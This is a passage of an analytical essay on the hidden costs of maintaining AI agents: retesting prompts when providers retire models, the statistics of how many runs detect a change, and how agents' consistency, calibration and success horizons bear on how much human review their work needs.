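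Commey (2026) shows in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* that adding sensible-looking instructions to a prompt can sharply lower a model's score. Commey added general rules to prompts for two small models from 2024, with 30 test cases per task. Stricter rules about output format helped both models extract data. But in a task that required answers with citations to supplied documents, placing general rules after the user's question lowered one model's score from 26 out of 30 to 9. Commey didn't test prompts carried over from a weaker model to a stronger one, so the result supports only the general point that extra instructions can hurt and that their effect depends on the model and the task.

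A firm can look for outdated lines in a prompt by removing them one at a time and rerunning the test, as Anthropic did when it found that its word limit was making Claude Code's work worse. A dozen such lines would require a dozen more rounds of testing.

### Why testing takes so many runs

A single wrong answer may be due to chance, so a firm has to run the same case many times on both models. Suppose the old model gets one case right with probability p₁ and the new model with probability p₂. The usual approximation for the number of runs needed on each model is

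**n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²**

The constant 7.85 comes from choosing an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the test's "power") and a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. For a fall from 90% to 70%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.21) ÷ 0.04, or about 59 runs per model. A fall to 50% is easier to detect and takes about 17.

Testing 100 emails this way takes 59 runs per email on each of the two models, or 11,800 requests in total. With 100 separate tests at the 5% level, about five emails would show a difference even if the models were identical. Keeping the chance of any false alarm across the set to about 5% requires roughly 140 runs per email on each model.

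Requests are cheap for short emails. At $1.50 per million tokens, the price of Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, 11,800 requests of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $18, plus the charge for the answers. The same number of tests would cost $23,600 for an agent that spends $2 on each task. Scoring can cost more than running the model. Drawing on earlier studies, Commey puts the cost per thousand answers at roughly one cent for an exact comparison, $10 to $50 for another model's judgment, and over $1,000 for a person's. Urgency ratings need only the exact comparison once the staff have agreed on the right answers, but a workflow that drafts replies to customers needs a model or a person to judge each reply.

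For most firms, it is more useful to know whether the new model handles leak emails worse than the old one overall than to know how it handles each email. The same formula applies if the firm runs 59 different leak emails once each, and the result then covers the whole category instead of one customer's wording. Smaller changes are harder to detect. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% takes about 196 emails per model, which is near the top of the 50 to 200 cases that Commey recommends for a test that runs on every change. Using the same emails for both models reduces that number somewhat, because most emails will give the same result with both.

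### Choosing what to test

Testing would be much cheaper if a firm could tell beforehand which cases were at risk. But in an August 2026 study by Sheng and Lu, no single signal was reliable everywhere, and combining several rarely did better than using the best one alone. The study did show that a system could send its riskiest cases back to the old model, which might help during a gradual release but not after the old model is retired.

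A firm can instead choose its tests by how much harm a failure would do. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, April 2026) proposes three controls for this. A "production contract" states what the workflow must do, with a measurable threshold. A test suite groups cases by type of risk and scores each group separately, so that gains in one can't hide losses in another. A "compatibility gate" then blocks any new model that misses a threshold until someone has reviewed it. The coffee-machine firm might require every answer to be a bare number from 1 to 5, and at least 95% of leaks to get a 4 or 5, regardless of the average.

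Chishti and colleagues tested 25 prompts on seven Claude models, running each three to five times. Code for logins and databases was largely stable across models, but output in a fixed data format was much less so. One database function passed every test one day and failed one the next on the same model, which they take as a possible sign that the provider had changed the model without notice. It could equally be chance, because something that works 90% of the time has a 41% chance of failing at least once in five runs. They acknowledge that they chose their thresholds by intuition and don't know how many runs are enough.

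A gate also works only for optional upgrades. If the provider shuts down the old model or reroutes its requests to another, the firm can no longer keep using it.

### Longer notice, interchangeable models and other remedies

Kim wants providers to give longer notice and argues that they would lose few customers by doing so, since only 8% of projects that named their new model had moved to another provider. But the low figure may instead be a reason for providers to keep notice short. If customers stay after short notice, providers lose little by giving it, and running old models for longer takes capacity they want for new ones. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity that keeps a model available after its shutdown, which could suit a large firm with a lot to test.

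A reminder is easier to provide than extra notice and has some of the same benefit. OpenAI's API can report a model's shutdown date, so a short program could check it every week and alert someone who still works at the firm. Kim suggests a check that makes a project's tests fail before the date arrives, and thinks it would have prevented most of the late moves. It would at least have warned the programmers as well as the account owner, but the programmers would still have had to test the replacement model.

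Many developers put a layer of software between their program and the model so that they can switch providers' models without rewriting requests. The study's medians don't support Kim's claim that having such a layer already in place makes the fix smaller. The median move added 20 lines in projects with a layer and 8 in projects without one. Projects with a layer are probably more complicated to begin with, so the difference isn't evidence that layers make things worse. Moves were late about as often in projects with a layer (70%) as in those without (72%). A layer lets a program send the same requests to different models, but it doesn't make the models answer alike. The firm's emails would reach the new model without any trouble and could still come back with twice as many 5s.

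A firm can be sure its model won't be retired only if it runs the model on its own computers. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, and a firm that has downloaded these can run the same version for as long as it has suitable hardware. Renting an open model from a host doesn't give the same protection, because the host can withdraw it, as DigitalOcean does on 14 days' notice. But running a model in-house means buying or renting powerful computers and having someone to look after them. That makes sense for a business whose decisions must stay the same for years, or one that can't send its data outside. The coffee-machine firm would take on far more maintenance than it avoided, and would give up the improvements in newer models.

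Agents can do much of the work of moving to a new model. OpenAI already offers a way for its coding agent, Codex, to migrate a project to the recommended replacement, and 43% of the code changes in Kim's study were labelled as written with an AI assistant's help. An agent can find every place that names the old model, correct the settings, run both models on the saved emails and list the ratings that differ. It can also try removing old instructions one by one, which is tedious for a person. This could cut the firm's seven hours to perhaps three or four, most of it spent agreeing on the correct ratings. If the agent also sets those ratings, the test will measure only whether the new model agrees with the agent.

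## What maintenance costs show about agents' reliability

The hours people spend maintaining agents don't directly measure how reliable the agents are, because even a perfect agent would need some upkeep. If the coffee-machine firm's agent never made a mistake, the staff would still have to agree on the correct ratings before they could know that. "Reliable" also has several meanings, which call for different amounts of supervision.

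### Two agents that both succeed 90% of the time

An agent is capable of a task if it can succeed at all, even if it needs several attempts. Its average success is the share of attempts that succeed across a set of tasks. It is consistent if it succeeds every time at a task it can do, and predictable if someone can tell in advance when it will fail.

An agent can become more capable and still be unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations. But it occasionally misread nuanced instructions, and on a more open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success to focus on. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

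Suppose a firm can choose between two agents that each get 90% of its invoices right. Agent A handles domestic invoices perfectly but always fails on foreign ones, which make up a tenth of the total. Agent B fails at random on one attempt in ten.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of k successes in a row is p^k. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time therefore has about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of getting ten attempts in a row right. To have a 90% chance, it would have to succeed 99% of the time.

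| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| Gets ten randomly chosen invoices right | 35% | 35% |
| Gets one randomly chosen invoice right ten times in a row | 90% | 35% |
| Gets ten domestic invoices right | 100% | 35% |
| People's time per invoice | 10.5 minutes | 52.4 minutes |

The last row uses the earlier delegation example, in which a task takes 60 minutes by hand and an escaped error costs 1,500. With agent A, someone does the foreign invoices by hand and leaves the rest to the agent unchecked. With agent B, someone has to review every invoice, which saves less than eight minutes per invoice, and 2% of invoices still contain an error after review.

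The firm gets this benefit from agent A only once someone notices that the foreign invoices are the problem. Until then, it has to check agent A's work as much as agent B's.

### When the arithmetic misleads

People often estimate an agent's chance of completing a long task as p^k, where p is its chance of getting each step right and k is the number of steps. This assumes that failures are independent and that the agent never corrects a mistake. Under those assumptions, an agent that gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time should fail about two times in three.

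METR's data show that failures on repeated attempts are far from independent. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it solved the mixed ones half the time, its average success rate would be 50%. If attempts were independent, that rate would give it a 0.1% chance of solving a randomly chosen task ten times in a row, but its actual chance would be about 33%. METR normally runs each task six times, though, so an agent could still fail a seventh attempt at a task it "always" solves.

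Agents also correct some of their own mistakes. If the agent in the ten-step example fixes half of its errors, each step succeeds 95% of the time and the whole task about 60%. If it fixes nine in ten, the whole task succeeds about 90% of the time. METR describes a typical long task as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems. An agent that couldn't recover from a failed attempt would hardly ever finish such a task.

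However, an agent can correct only the mistakes it notices. It will usually fix code that crashes, but it won't look for emails it doesn't know it has dropped. The simple formula therefore underestimates reliability when the agent can notice its errors, and is closer to the truth when it can't. The formula can even overestimate reliability when one mistake makes the next more likely, as with inherited failures.

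### Measuring reliability with repeated runs

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures reliability separately from accuracy by running 15 models five times per task on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and working with files. In τ-bench, the agent deals with simulated airline customers and can issue refunds or change bookings. An earlier check found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the paper uses only the other 26.

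Each task's consistency score is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded, and an agent's score is the average across tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. With enough runs, agent A would score 1 and agent B would score 0.64.

Consistency was low for all the models, and the newest ones didn't reliably improve on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of approaching a task. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from one run to the next, but in a different order.

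The researchers measured predictability by asking each agent after every task how confident it was. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. But an agent that reports 90% confidence on every task and succeeds on 90% of them is perfectly calibrated, and its confidence reports don't help anyone choose which results to check. To be useful for that, an agent has to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, which the researchers call discrimination. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse.

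Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of rapid gains in capability brought only small improvements in reliability. Agents could still be failing much less often than before, because the consistency score is designed not to measure how often they succeed. If an agent used to fail the same half of its tasks every time and now fails the same twentieth, it makes a tenth as many mistakes, but its consistency score hasn't changed. If it goes from always failing a task to solving it half the time, its score even falls. But an agent that succeeds on 99% of attempts can't score below 0.96, so very high accuracy would also make agents consistent.

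The newest models in the study, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all have successors. The study also ran each benchmark with only one harness, and another could have given different results. The findings are therefore better evidence that accuracy and reliability can diverge than of how reliable today's best agents are.

The overall reliability score also leaves out the harm that failures do, because an average could hide a rare disaster. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are benign but some are catastrophic. If 999 out of 1,000 errors take up ten minutes each and the other takes up 10,000 minutes, the average is about 20 minutes, and half of it comes from an error that a small audit would almost certainly miss.

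Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable on its own. The delegation formula gives a similar result for Agent B. It saves a little time with a reviewer, but without one it takes 155 minutes of the firm's time per invoice, far more than doing the work by hand.

### Task lengths at 50% and 80% success

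Besides the 50% time horizon, METR publishes an 80% horizon, the length of task at which an agent should succeed four times in five. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's figures for GPT-5, released in August 2025, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The 80% horizon is therefore less than a fifth as long as the 50% horizon.

METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates. If GPT-5's ratio still holds, a model that finishes week-long tasks half the time would finish seven-hour tasks 80% of the time. This estimate is rough because the measurements are uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a plausible range from 5.3 to 66 hours.

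Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* recommends the 80% horizon as the more useful figure for deciding how much work an agent can do without review. But an agent still fails one time in five on tasks of that length. If a fifteen-minute review catches 80% of errors, skipping it saves time only when an escaped error adds less than about two hours of work.

For a firm that wants to skip review, the 99% horizon would be more useful, but METR doesn't publish it. Extending GPT-5's curve to 99% gives a horizon of about half a minute. METR warns that measuring this properly would require many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken tasks could badly distort the result.

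### Supervising agents with uneven success rates

According to EconoTimes' summary of OpenAI's November report, agents' success rate without help between 1 August and 18 October ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models.

Suppose a monitoring or serving-code task takes three hours by hand, and a person checks the agent's work and redoes it whenever it fails. If the check catches every failure, delegating saves time on average as long as briefing and checking together take less than three hours multiplied by the agent's success rate. The limit is 142 minutes for monitoring but only 45 for serving code. A supervisor who knew only the average of the two success rates, 52%, would set the limit at 94 minutes for both, and would lose time on serving code whenever briefing and checking took more than 45 minutes.

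Work that agents get right 79% of the time can require more checking than work they get right 25% of the time, if its failures are harder to notice. Serving code that doesn't work will often fail a test. But an agent that misses a problem while monitoring a training run may report that all is well, and a supervisor would have to inspect the run to discover the mistake.

Supervisors also have several agents to watch. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents running at once. In October, agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided. At that rate, about two of every four agents will need help or fail, and the supervisor doesn't know which two. If the failures are independent, all four will finish unaided less than 5% of the time.

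OpenAI's success rates are uncertain. In its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether tasks had succeeded and left out those whose outcome was unclear. Such tasks are probably hard for a supervisor to judge too. If they made up 30% of the total and the agents succeeded on 46% of the others, the success rate across all tasks could be from 32% to 62%. OpenAI has since updated its method.

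OpenAI also cautions that researchers may have changed what they give to agents, so better agents may not account for all of the doubling in that rate since March. Suppose researchers had split their requests evenly between monitoring and serving code, then moved to four monitoring tasks for every serving task. Average success would rise from 52% to 68% with the same agent. The agents have almost certainly improved too, since METR's time horizons grew rapidly on tasks that the agents' users didn't choose. But the data don't show how much of OpenAI's increase came from better agents and how much from better delegation.

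### Does costly upkeep mean that agents are unreliable?

Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people, in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. That category included both inaccurate answers and the burden of checking them. Grouping the two makes sense because mistakes are the reason for checking, but maintenance can be expensive for other reasons.

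| Another cause of high upkeep | What a firm would observe |
|---|---|
| Weak tests | People's own changes also cause many later repairs, and repairs fall when the tests improve |
| Vague requests | Capable people given the same request also produce the wrong thing, and more detail fixes the agent's work |
| More work attempted | Total cost rises, but the cost per task of the same kind and difficulty doesn't |
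| Strict or inconsistent reviewers | Reviewers who don't know who wrote a change reject people's work about as often, or disagree about the same change |
| Short notice from providers | The extra hours come around retirement dates, in workflows that had been working well |

Faulty tests can make an agent look worse than it is. In the full set of τ-bench tasks, some answer keys were wrong and counted correct work as failure, so agents that were rightly confident appeared overconfident. Accuracy and calibration improved when Rabanser and colleagues used only the tasks without these faults. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* also notes that the ranking of agents can change with the choice of tasks or judge.

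A failure caused by a vague request is easy to mistake for one caused by an agent's sensitivity to wording. If the agent improves only when someone adds a missing fact, the request was probably too vague. But "Cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" are equally clear, so an agent that handles only one of them correctly is unreliable. Rabanser and colleagues found that models differed a lot in how well they handled rewording, although most handled tool failures and changes in data format well.

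People are delegating more work to agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), which uses data from OpenAI's Codex, found that active users rose more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. The share of individual users who had asked for at least one task that would take a person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Suppose a firm used to delegate 100 tasks a month and 10% needed repair. If it now delegates 400 and 5% need repair, monthly repairs have doubled from 10 to 20, although the agent's work needs repair half as often. If the new tasks are also harder, the repair rate could rise without the agent having got worse.

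A firm can test how strict its reviewers are by mixing agents' changes with people's and hiding who wrote them. In METR's study, maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, and agents still did worse after a correction for that strictness. Strict reviewing therefore can't fully explain the worse results of those 2025 models.

Short notice of a model change can be costly even if neither model is unreliable, because two perfectly consistent models can still give a 5 to different emails. If the same workflow runs without trouble on a model the firm has downloaded, the provider's schedule is a more likely cause of the cost than unreliability.

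Time spent on review is particularly weak evidence of unreliability, because people have to review even a good agent's work until they know the agent is good. In the earlier example, reviewers needed about 235 error-free audits to justify stopping. Repairs are better evidence, provided the request was clear and a competent person would have avoided the fault.

### Does less supervision mean that agents are more reliable?

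Conversely, people watching agents less doesn't prove that the agents have improved, though it is sometimes reasonable to infer this. OpenAI reported in September that attendance had fallen at several sessions where teams helped researchers troubleshoot their experiments, and that one team had stopped holding them. Researchers were also posting fewer questions in a main technical support channel, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel where those questions had moved. It links the decline to agents that are good at this kind of troubleshooting. That is plausible, because researchers whose experiments still failed after an agent's help would have good reason to ask a person.

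People don't ask for help with errors they haven't noticed. Suppose the coffee-machine firm's staff check 100 email ratings in January and find ten mistakes, then check 20 in June and find two. The error rate is 10% in both months, but they record 80% fewer mistakes in June because they check fewer ratings, and they would record none if they stopped checking.

People may also check less because they have more agents to watch. The Rundown AI reports that agents at OpenAI ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. A researcher who spent eight hours doing nothing but checking would have about ten and a half minutes for each hour of agent work. A more accurate agent can also tempt workers to stop checking altogether, as in the model of Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi.

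In Faros AI's records, unreviewed merges and monthly incidents both rose with heavier AI use, which is a reason not to treat less review as a sign of better code. If reviewers were checking less because the code had improved, we would expect fewer incidents per change. But the two figures may not describe the same teams, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

Experience with an agent could make people better or worse at supervising it. Someone who has used one for a year may know that it handles domestic invoices well and check only the foreign ones, which takes less time and catches just as many errors. Someone else may have seen so many correct invoices that they no longer read any of them properly. *A paradox of AI fluency* gives some reason for optimism, since it found that the most fluent users missed a much smaller share of failures than beginners did. But it compared different groups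 of users, and naturally careful people may be more likely to become fluent.

To tell these cases apart, a firm can regularly check a random sample of the agent's work, including work that nobody reviews any more, and be equally thorough each time. If supervision and the sample's error rate both fall, the agent has probably improved or people are giving it more suitable tasks. The firm can tell which by rerunning a fixed set of old tasks. If the sample's error rate stays the same while people report fewer problems, they have probably stopped looking for them.
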